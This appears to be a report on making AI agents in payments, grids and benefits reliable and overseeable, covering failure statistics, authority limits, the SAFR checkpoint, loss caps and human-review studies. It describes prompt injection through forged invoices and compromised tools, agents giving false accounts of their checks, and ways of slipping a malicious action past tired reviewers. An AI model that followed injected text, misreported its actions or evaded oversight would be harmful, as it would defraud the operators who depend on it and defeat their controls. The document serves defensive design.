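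Many agents make decisions much less often than a flight computer, which shortens the time needed to test them. Butler and Finelli's estimate of a million years is for software that handles ten inputs a second. The estimate falls to 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. By their formula, the tester would still need more than 400 million cases on average to see one failure, and would have to know the right answer to each. Testers of a benefits or switching agent are therefore more likely to run short of realistic cases with reliable answers than of computing time.

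### Long tasks, large volumes and severe errors

An agent that is reliable on each step can still be unreliable on a whole job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 99% of such jobs, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents sometimes notice a failed step and try again, so 37% may be too low. But an agent can also carry an early misreading through every later step, and retrying those steps won't fix it.

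Volume has a similar effect. A payment agent that is right 99.99% of the time makes 100 errors a day if it handles a million payments daily, or 36,500 a year. High volume does make the error rate easy to measure, provided that someone can tell which payments were wrong, because the bank would have 30,000 results in about 43 minutes.

Whether 100 errors a day is acceptable depends on what the errors are. An agent that overpays 100 suppliers by £1 each loses £100 a day. An agent that sends £100,000 to a fraudster once every 1,000 days also loses £100 a day on average, though it makes only one error for every 100,000 the first agent makes. A small company could absorb the daily £100 for years but might not survive losing £100,000 at once.

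Rabanser and colleagues address this by scoring safety separately instead of including it in their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. In their tests on simulated airline customer service, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare.

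Their severity scale runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a severe one, so a severe violation counts only four times as much. That may be reasonable for airline refunds but not for a power grid, where a blackout is far more than four times as bad as a needless warning.

### Consistency over repeated runs

AI models are less dependable than people at repeating a task they have done correctly once, and researchers have begun to measure by how much. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks. They repeated every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail or return data in a different format. For each task, they calculated outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out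 of five scores 0.36.

Over those two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Outcome consistency stayed low for all of them, even though the researchers turned off adjustable randomness wherever a model allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Someone who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" could therefore get a different result.

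Recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on one of the two task sets they were no better at telling which tasks they had got wrong. This affects any design in which an agent passes doubtful cases to a person, because the agent has to recognise those cases. The customer-service set had only 26 usable tasks, and the study does not cover the newest models of late 2026, which came out too late.

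*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much easier material. Most people can answer each of its 544 questions in a minute or two. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then used the results to calculate how often it would answer all four versions in a family correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

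The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure, which required every answer to be right. Small differences between models also widened on that measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure (63.0% against 92.4%).

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers right in a row only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Testers will catch a consistent failure the first time they try the question, but an occasional failure can go unnoticed in a pilot and appear only in use.

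These percentages don't show how often the models would fail in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and the models answered without tools. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters more for an agent that processes scanned invoices than for one that works from database records. People also made mistakes, answering 91% correctly on a sample of one question from each family. Even so, a bank needs to measure its agent's consistency to know whether it handles the thousandth payment as reliably as the first.

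### Safeguards that fail together

If no single component is reliable enough, adding another check can help. Suppose a bank uses two checks that each miss 1% of forged invoices. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of forgeries (0.01 × 0.01) get past both, a hundredth of the share that gets past one check alone.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a supplier database that contains the forger's bank details. That shared cause makes both checks fail 0.1% of the time. The remaining misses coincide by chance in another 0.008% of cases, so about 108 out of 100,000 forgeries would get past both checks instead of 10. A third check that relied on the same database would barely help, because the shared 0.1% would remain.

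Functional-safety engineers include this effect in their calculations as the fraction of failures that have a common cause. The 61508 Association's *T6A019 Technical Guide IMC Teesside 2012 SIL Calculations Easy or Difficult* (2023) lists values of 1%, 5% and 10%, so a shared fraction of one tenth is within the range engineers use for equipment. The fraction is harder to estimate for software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million test inputs through 27 separate versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

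Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers never influence one another. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that the next version is more likely to fail on it too. The same pattern appears in *Humanity's First Exam*, where 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a spatial puzzle, although they came from three companies. A second model from another supplier may therefore be a weaker check than it appears.

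Agents built on the same model are likely to share even more of their errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which such agents failed together so often that multiplying their individual reliabilities gave the wrong figure for their combined reliability. Similar dependence among trading agents could lead to herding, in which many buy or sell at once.

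Testing can easily miss cases where several versions of a program fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester would probably not see it happen in 100 years of observation. The tester might then conclude that the versions were independent and overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

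The design of the checks gives better evidence that they are independent. HSE recommends different technologies, separate power supplies and physical separation, and warns that shared maintenance and management can also undermine independence. For the invoice agent, a second check might be to telephone the supplier on a number the bank recorded years ago, which a forged email can't alter.

A person can also serve as a check, but HSE gives this little credit. It typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the right action one time in ten, even in a well-designed control system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one time in 100. A clerk who approves payments by reading the same forged email that misled the agent may fail more often than one time in ten.

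### Evidence after a change

All these calculations assume that the agent in use is the one the tester examined. But suppliers replace models, and developers rewrite prompts and connect new tools. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so an operator should record every change and retest the parts it affects. They also count an agent's saved experience as a change if it alters later behaviour, so an agent with a memory can drift from its tested state without any update from the supplier.

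An operator might not control when the model behind its agent changes. While researchers were preparing *Humanity's First Exam*, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to select questions, and redirected requests to its successor. A bank whose payment agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash would then have been running the new model with test results only for the old one.

Changing a model's settings can greatly affect how consistently it answers. Kelly and colleagues compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered whole families consistently 67.6% of the time at its highest setting and 35.3% at low effort. A firm that lowered the setting to save money would need new evidence of reliability, even if it kept the same model and prompt.

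New versions are often better, but a higher average score doesn't show that a new version avoids every error the old one avoided. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the consistency measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about bug fixes. A bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so people can regain confidence in a repaired program only after it has run for a long time without trouble.

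They also give a formula for the chance that a development method will succeed again. If it has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and the observer knows nothing else, the expected chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a supplier's last eight model versions all met a bank's threshold, the formula gives a 90% chance that the ninth will too. That is a reason to try the new version, but it is far too weak to support a claim of one error in 10,000. At 700 live payments a day, collecting 30,000 fresh results would take 43 days, so the bank would never finish if the supplier changed the model every month. It would have to rely on stored test cases that it could rerun quickly, and accept that forgers' methods may have changed since it collected them.

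Replacing the model affects some evidence less than the rest. If the switching agent's commands pass through a separate program that checks line loads, tests of that program remain valid as long as the program, its data and the format of the commands stay the same. But the program may have to act more or less often. In the hospital example, the utility expected the agent to make one dangerous proposal a year and the check to fail once in 500 demands. If a new model made ten such proposals a year, the same check would allow one outage every 50 years instead of one every 500.

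## How are limits on an agent's authority set and enforced?

An authority limit is a rule on which actions an agent may take, up to what size and under what conditions. Software outside the model enforces it. For example, a company might let its payment agent pay only existing suppliers, up to $1,000 at a time. The limit reduces the harm that a mistake or a forgery can do, though it doesn't make the agent more accurate. Limits matter most for severe failures, because testing often can't show that they are rare enough.

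### Sorting actions by risk

One agent usually performs actions with very different risks, so a single limit for the whole agent is too loose for some actions and too strict for others. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. The operator has four main options for each action: let it run automatically, let it run but flag it for review, forbid it, or hold it at an approval gate until a person accepts or rejects it.

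A company might sort its invoice agent's actions like this:

| Action | Harm if wrong | Likelihood of error | Reversible? | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare an invoice with the purchase order | Low | Low | Yes | Automatic |
| Correct a delivery charge in the company's records | Low | Moderate | Yes | Automatic, with a flag |
| Pay a small invoice from a long-standing supplier | Moderate | Low | Sometimes | Automatic, with a flag |
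| Pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed | High | High | Rarely | Human approval |
| Raise its own payment limit | High | Unknown | Not reliably | Forbidden |

Two payments of the same amount to the same supplier can fall in different rows, so the company has to classify the circumstances as well as the type of action. The model behind the agent matters less. In a reply to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Certavixx Technologies argued that one model can draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions or make treasury payments, so controls should depend on the authority an organisation delegates and the harm that could follow.

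In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched some of the most detailed guidance on judging these risks. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) describes it as the world's first governance framework designed specifically for agents. The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), separates an agent's action-space, meaning the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it decides what to do. An organisation can restrict either one. For example, it could let an agent investigate a problem by any method but not change any files, or let it change files only by following a fixed procedure.

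IMDA also lists factors that raise the impact of an error and factors that raise its likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can see sensitive data, and whether it can change records or only read them. Errors are more likely when the task is complex, when several agents interact, or when the agent plans its own steps. Access to outside systems appears in both lists because an agent connected to the web can leak data and pick up instructions that an attacker has planted there.

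It can be hard to judge whether an action is reversible. A meeting is easy to reschedule, but an email to a customer is hard to take back, and a change to a record may be hard to undo if it has already led to a contract or sale. The likelihood of an error is even harder to judge. For example, 500 test runs without an error can't rule out an error rate of 0.6%. If each error lost $1 million, that rate would mean an average loss of $6,000 per payment. A low estimate of likelihood is therefore a poor reason to automate an action whose errors would be both severe and irreversible.

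In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

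Dayos classes password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, which is true when the right person requests one. If an impostor requests it, a second reset won't recover whatever the impostor read or copied in the meantime. The company would need to treat a reset for an administrator's account, or one requested from an unfamiliar device, as a different action.

Some operators add time limits to these treatments. R-fx Networks' *Action tiers* describes a server-security tool that makes certain changes immediately, then notifies an operator, who has 15 minutes to veto them. By default, the tool also denies any command it doesn't recognise. IMDA similarly recommends denying an action when no policy covers it or its approvers are unreachable.

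According to the Australian Signals Directorate, system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that mistakes a forged invoice for a real one is also likely to class the payment as routine. A rule outside the agent would still hold the payment for approval, but this helps only if the person approving it has the time and information to judge it.

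### Why a limit in the prompt is weak

The easiest way to set a limit is to write it in the prompt, the text instructions that the model receives, for example "never pay more than $1,000". The model processes that sentence along with the invoices, emails and tool results it reads, and nothing guarantees that it will comply. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. A forged invoice might include a line stating that the finance director has suspended the limit.

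Instructions have some effect, since cheating dropped under Kouremetis's strictest ones. But a limit on payments has to hold when the model is mistaken or under attack, which is when instructions are least reliable. IMDA warns that a model may bypass or "forget" safeguards in a prompt, and that users tend to write them differently.

When a limit is enforced outside the model, the payment software compares the amount in the agent's request with $1,000 and rejects anything higher. It never reads the forged invoice, so the claim about the finance director can't affect the comparison. Engineers can also test the limit by submitting requests for $999, $1,000 and $1,001.

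IMDA recommends the same approach for other limits. If an agent should not use a tool, the organisation should block access to it rather than tell the agent not to use it. If an agent must complete steps in a fixed order, developers should build that order into the workflow.

Fixed rules don't suit every risk. A program can't easily check whether a letter to a benefits claimant is misleading, because a letter can mislead in many ways. IMDA accepts that a second model may be the best safeguard in such cases, and advises more monitoring or human review when a limit is less reliable. Prompts also remain useful, because an agent that has been told its limits will make fewer requests that the software has to block.

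### The confused deputy

The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies that issued the May 2026 guidance sort the risks of agents into five kinds. The examples in the table come from that guidance.

| Kind of risk | How it arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | A calendar assistant can see everyone's meetings |
| Design and configuration | Developers set the system up insecurely | The system checks permissions once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result |
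| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways nobody intended | An agent that must maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread failures | One agent invents information and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and the logs don't show which one erred |

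Because of these risks, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would exclude many of the payment, grid and benefits decisions that regulators are now considering. But the same document recommends controls such as human approval for high-impact actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for higher-risk tasks.

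One of their scenarios shows how excessive access can cause harm even if the agent follows its instructions. An organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and deal with suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and uses it to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

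Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The deputy is a program with more authority than the person misusing it. In the scenario, the financial system confirms that the procurement agent may approve payments but does not check who wanted the payment.

One remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well. IMDA advises that people should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. An agent acting for a user should be able to take only the actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take. In another of the agencies' scenarios, somebody outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete logs, so it deletes them. If the system also checked the requester's permissions, it could install the patch and refuse the deletion.

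This check would not stop every attack. Suppose the finance director tells the procurement agent to process the week's invoices, and the compromised tool adds a false one. The director and the agent both have permission to pay invoices, so the false invoice passes the check. The organisation also needs limits on what the agent can do that apply no matter who it is acting for.

### Mechanisms that enforce a limit

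Most enforcement starts with a separate identity for each agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, recording it in a central registry and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed. If five agents shared one password, the company couldn't tell from the logs which one had made a payment, and couldn't block one without blocking all five. IMDA adds that each identity should be linked to a responsible person or department, and that records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user.

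A company may not recognize an agent identity that works inside another company. In September, Vaughn (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard* that the three payment companies had committed to making their systems work together but had not provided technical specifications or a timeline.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A procurement agent, for example, might need to read contracts but not change them. An organisation can enforce this for tools with an allow list, which names the tools an agent may use and blocks all others. A list of forbidden tools is weaker because it misses any tool that nobody thought to include. Allow lists need upkeep, and they do little to restrict an agent that operates a web browser. Such an agent can click and type almost anywhere a person can, so a list with "browser"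 as its only entry may still permit hundreds of actions.

The agencies also recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. These are digital keys that prove an agent may use a system, created when the agent needs them and set to expire soon afterwards. A thief can use a stolen key only until it expires, whereas a permanent key remains useful until somebody notices the theft.

Even when an agent has a valid credential, a central service should authorise each request as it arrives, using the current rules. The agencies describe a customer-support agent whose system checked its permissions at start-up and then reused the answer. When an attacker took over a scheduling component, the old approvals still worked, so the attacker reached account-management functions and then the agents that handled billing and refunds.

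Separation of duties divides a risky job so that no single agent can complete it. One agent could read invoices and propose payments, while another releases them without reading the suppliers' emails. A forged email could then influence the proposal but couldn't directly reach the agent that releases the money. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. The agents' agreement is weaker evidence if they share a model or a database.

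Agents also hand work to other agents, whose access can outlast the task. A helper agent created to search old contracts for an audit, for example, might keep its access for years. The agencies therefore want delegated authority to expire at a set time, with a record of who granted it. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. According to IMDA, current identity systems do not easily handle agents that serve several users or create further agents, so these rules may be hard to apply with existing software.

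Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, combines several of these mechanisms in its payroll agent, another of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that is valid only for that pay cycle. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware and the agent sees only reference codes, so a prompt injection can't extract the underlying data from the agent.

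### SAFR, a checkpoint for financial agents

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for runtime authorisation in finance. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa.

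SAFR is an industry proposal, not a rule. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. In August, MAS was still finalising separate guidelines on AI risk that cover agents.

Suppose a bank's agent wants to pay $800 to a customer's furniture supplier. Under SAFR, the agent must first submit a "governance envelope", which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* (2026) describes as a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope here would contain the amount, the payee, the invoice and the checks the agent made.

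The agent identity component then compares the agent with its entry in the bank's registry before any other check runs, so an unregistered agent gets no further. In the procurement scenario, however, the attacker worked through a genuine agent, which would pass this check, so later checks would have to catch the fraud.

For those checks, the bank uses its controls repository, a rulebook it can configure. The rules come from company policy, regulation, the terms of financial products and customer mandates. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) explains that some controls have definite answers, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, while others are often matters of probability, such as whether the evidence for a payment is good enough.

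The disposition engine applies the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The examples below are illustrative.

| Outcome | What happens | Example for the $800 payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-execute | The payment goes through | The customer buys from this supplier every month |
| Observe | The payment goes through with a flag for monitoring | The supplier is familiar but the amount is unusual |
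| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | The supplier's bank details changed this week |
| Deny | The bank blocks the payment | The customer's mandate doesn't cover furniture |

According to Boksic, five factors influence the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is. To judge how unusual an action is, the bank must know what is normal for each agent, so a newly deployed agent may need stricter treatment until it has a history.

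Finally, the audit log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it. The bank can add entries but can't alter old ones without leaving evidence. If the $800 goes to a forger, investigators can use the log to find out whether the agent supplied false information or the bank's rules were too loose.

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. Developers can build an agent so that it produces an envelope before each action, or the bank can place a gateway between its existing agents and other systems to intercept their requests. The second method works only if the agents have no other route, since an agent with its own credentials for the payment network could bypass the gateway.

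The envelope is a weak point because much of its content comes from the agent. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could make an agent submit a false but consistent account of its checks. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests to other software. Treblle, which published Boksic's article, sells software that makes such records, but the recommendation is sound because a bank should not rely only on an agent's description of its actions to verify them.

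Companies have applied SAFR to payments, wealth management and work with clients. These uses show the design is practical, but measuring its effect on safety would require counting the harmful actions it stopped and missed.

### How much an agent can lose before it stops

A limit on each payment does not by itself limit the total loss. If an agent starts paying the wrong parties, the money keeps leaving until somebody notices and stops it. Let *c* be the cap per payment, *r* the number of payments per minute and *t* the minutes needed to detect the problem and stop the agent. The largest possible loss, *L*, is:

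*L* = *c* × *r* × *t*

With a cap of $1,000 per payment, 50 payments a minute and ten minutes to detect and stop the problem, the loss can reach 1,000 × 50 × 10, or $500,000. This assumes that every payment is wrong and at the cap, and that the company recovers nothing, but an attacker who has learned the cap will aim for exactly that. If detection took three days, as in AISI's July incident, the loss could reach $216 million.

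The table shows what the company gains by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Largest loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | $500,000 |
| Halve the cap per payment, to $500 | $250,000 |
| Stop the agent in two minutes instead of ten | $100,000 |
| Allow five payments a minute instead of 50 | $50,000 |
| Add a cumulative cap of $20,000 a day | $20,000 |

A cumulative cap limits the total the agent can pay over a period. In this example the agent would reach it after 20 payments, or 24 seconds, and the software would block the next payment even if nobody had noticed anything wrong. If *K* is the cumulative cap, the largest possible loss within the period is the smaller of *K* and *c* × *r* × *t*. Without a cumulative cap, an attacker who wants $100,000 can get around the cap per payment by having the agent send 100 payments of $1,000, which takes two minutes.

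How much a cap protects depends on what it covers, when it resets and how the software applies it. Ten agents with separate caps of $20,000 could lose $200,000 between them, so the company also needs a cap on the account they share. If the allowance resets at midnight, an attacker can take $20,000 just before and another $20,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit prevents this, but fraud that starts on Friday evening could still cost $60,000 by Monday morning. To avoid that, the company can keep an agent that reaches the cap blocked until a person has reviewed its payments. The software must also deduct each payment from the allowance at the moment of approval. Otherwise it could approve two simultaneous requests that each use the same last $1,000.

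A tight cap also stops legitimate payments. For example, a company that normally pays $15,000 a day might owe $60,000 at the end of a quarter. Terminal 3 handles this by setting a new cap for each payroll run, equal to the expected salaries plus a margin. On a $2 million payroll with a 1% margin, the agent could overpay by at most $20,000. The cap wouldn't stop it from sending the correct total to the wrong people, so the system also has to check each recipient.

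The formula works for other harms if the organisation counts those instead of money. If a benefits agent wrongly stops 30 claims an hour and nobody notices for an eight-hour day, 240 people lose their payments. A cap of 20 stopped claims a day, with a human reviewing any beyond that, would reduce the number to 20.

### Where limits fail

Software can enforce a rule correctly even when the rule is wrong. A company might cap payments to suppliers but forget refunds, which also send money out. A rule can also allow more than its author realised. In a case study from IMDA, Tencent describes a coding agent whose user has given standing approval for a type of command that downloads documentation. A later command might start the same way and then write an unexpected file. A simple check that matched only the start of the command would allow this, but Tencent's software can ask for fresh approval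 when a command looks suspicious.

A well-written rule can fail if the data it relies on is wrong. Suppose the payment software releases money only to bank accounts in the supplier database. If a forger has persuaded a clerk to change a supplier's account number there to the forger's own, the software will accept the forger's account. Rafy found a similar weakness in TwinGridShield, which released unsafe commands when its records overstated how much power the lines could carry.

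The hardest failures to prevent are sequences of permitted actions that are harmful only in combination. Suppose an agent may update a supplier's email address, change its bank details after confirmation from that address, and pay invoices below $1,000. An attacker asks the agent to replace the supplier's email address with one the attacker controls, uses it to confirm a new bank account, and then sends an invoice for $900. Each of the agent's actions complies with its own rule. Sarmah, summarising a paper on agents in finance, notes that a sequence can break a rule even when every step passes its own check.

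The company could add a rule for this sequence, such as no payments to a new account within a week of a change of email address. The software would then need to remember earlier actions, and somebody would have to foresee each dangerous combination. An agent with 20 permitted actions can perform 8,000 sequences of three, so nobody is likely to review them all. Removing one permission can be more effective. If the agent that pays invoices can't edit supplier records, it can't complete any sequence that depends on changing them.

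## When can a person stop or overrule an agent?

If an agent's limits allow a harmful action, protection depends on whether a person can override the agent by stopping, reversing or replacing what it is doing. Organisations often rely on this without checking that the person could act in time.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can stop or overrule an agent before, during or after an action. With an approval gate, a person decides before the agent acts. Under supervision, a person watches the agent act and can interrupt it. With later review, a person checks the result after the agent finishes and reverses any mistakes. Each of these works only if the person has time, independent information, competence, authority and a functioning control.

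| Condition | Approval before | Supervision during | Review afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The action can wait for the reviewer | The person can interrupt before harm occurs | The check comes while reversal is still possible |
| Independent information | The reviewer can check facts that the agent did not supply | Readings come from the equipment or the bank, not from the agent | The agent cannot edit the records of what it did |
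| Competence | The reviewer can judge this kind of action | The supervisor recognises abnormal behaviour quickly | The reviewer can trace the effects of an error |
| Authority | The reviewer may refuse, even if work falls behind | The supervisor may stop the agent without asking a manager | The reviewer may order a refund or restore a claim |
| Working control | Nothing proceeds without approval | The stop reaches every part of the system | The system can undo the action |

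The right method depends on the action. A payment to a new bank account can usually wait an hour for approval, but a command to relieve an overloaded power line may not be able to. Later review works for a corrected delivery charge, but not for a payment to a fraudster, who will have withdrawn the money by morning.

People can easily overlook independent information because agents readily describe their own work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

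People can also intervene before the agent proposes an action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers set restrictions in advance and planned jointly with their agents, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the results. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, but the agent may then depart from it.

### How many actions a person can review

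Suppose an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and each needs one minute of review. That makes 600 minutes of work an hour, which would occupy ten reviewers without a break. In general, if *N* is the number of actions per hour and *m* the minutes needed for each, the number of reviewers is:

*N* × *m* / 60

An organisation would need 42 people working 40 hours a week to fill ten posts day and night. If each review took five minutes instead of one, it would need 210 people.

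Reviewers can also spend more time on oversight than necessary. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. This gave them independent information but saved no work.

The usual answer is to send only some actions to a person. If the system escalates 1% of the 600 actions an hour, one reviewer has six cases an hour and ten minutes for each. Safety then depends on which six the system escalates. The share of harmful actions stopped is *s* × *d*, where *s* is the share that the system escalates and *d* is the share of those that the reviewer rejects. If *s* is 80% and *d* is 90%, people stop 72% of harmful actions. At one harmful action an hour, about seven a day still get through. Even a perfect reviewer could stop only 80%. If the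 system picked its 1% at random, the reviewer would never see 99% of the harmful actions.

Agents differ in how well they support the selection of cases for human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. An agent might have to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and state its confidence in the answer. The researchers then looked for the way to divide cases between the agent and a clinician that reached a set reliability with the least human review. Two agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. If 600 cases arrived each hour and each review took one minute, the first agent would need about four reviewers and the second about three.

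Escalating more cases to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then becomes less reliable with each further case. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, escalating everything let 57% of the dangerous ones through, whereas escalating 64% of actions let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless ones. The percentages are only illustrative, because Turan chose how quickly the simulated reviewer tires, and measuring this in real reviewers would require experiments with people.

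### How well people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment on agent approvals, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, so they failed far more often than the one time in ten that HSE uses as a working assumption for industrial operators. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result.

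The testers added little as a second check. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those, apparently because the commands also looked harmless to people. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a bank clerk would.

People without software experience did better, but in a much shorter session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. The figure falls to 32% if we exclude a harmless call to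 the airport, which most people allowed.

Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were shown. Their rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 but gave weaker protection. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control, although the study's design cannot separate that explanation from others.

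Outside the laboratory, many users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. When users stop reviewing requests, they show approval fatigue. It is similar to the alarm fatigue that safety engineers have long known in control rooms, where operators stop responding to alarms because so many are false.

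Errors that trigger no warning are even harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Although participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, and unsuccessful ones took 5.8.

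The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects (12 of 24) immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 if the agent completed one task correctly in between. Both comparisons involve small groups, but an organisation would be unwise to assume that one visible failure will keep its reviewers careful for long.

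Better displays give only limited help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

### When people trust advice too much or too little

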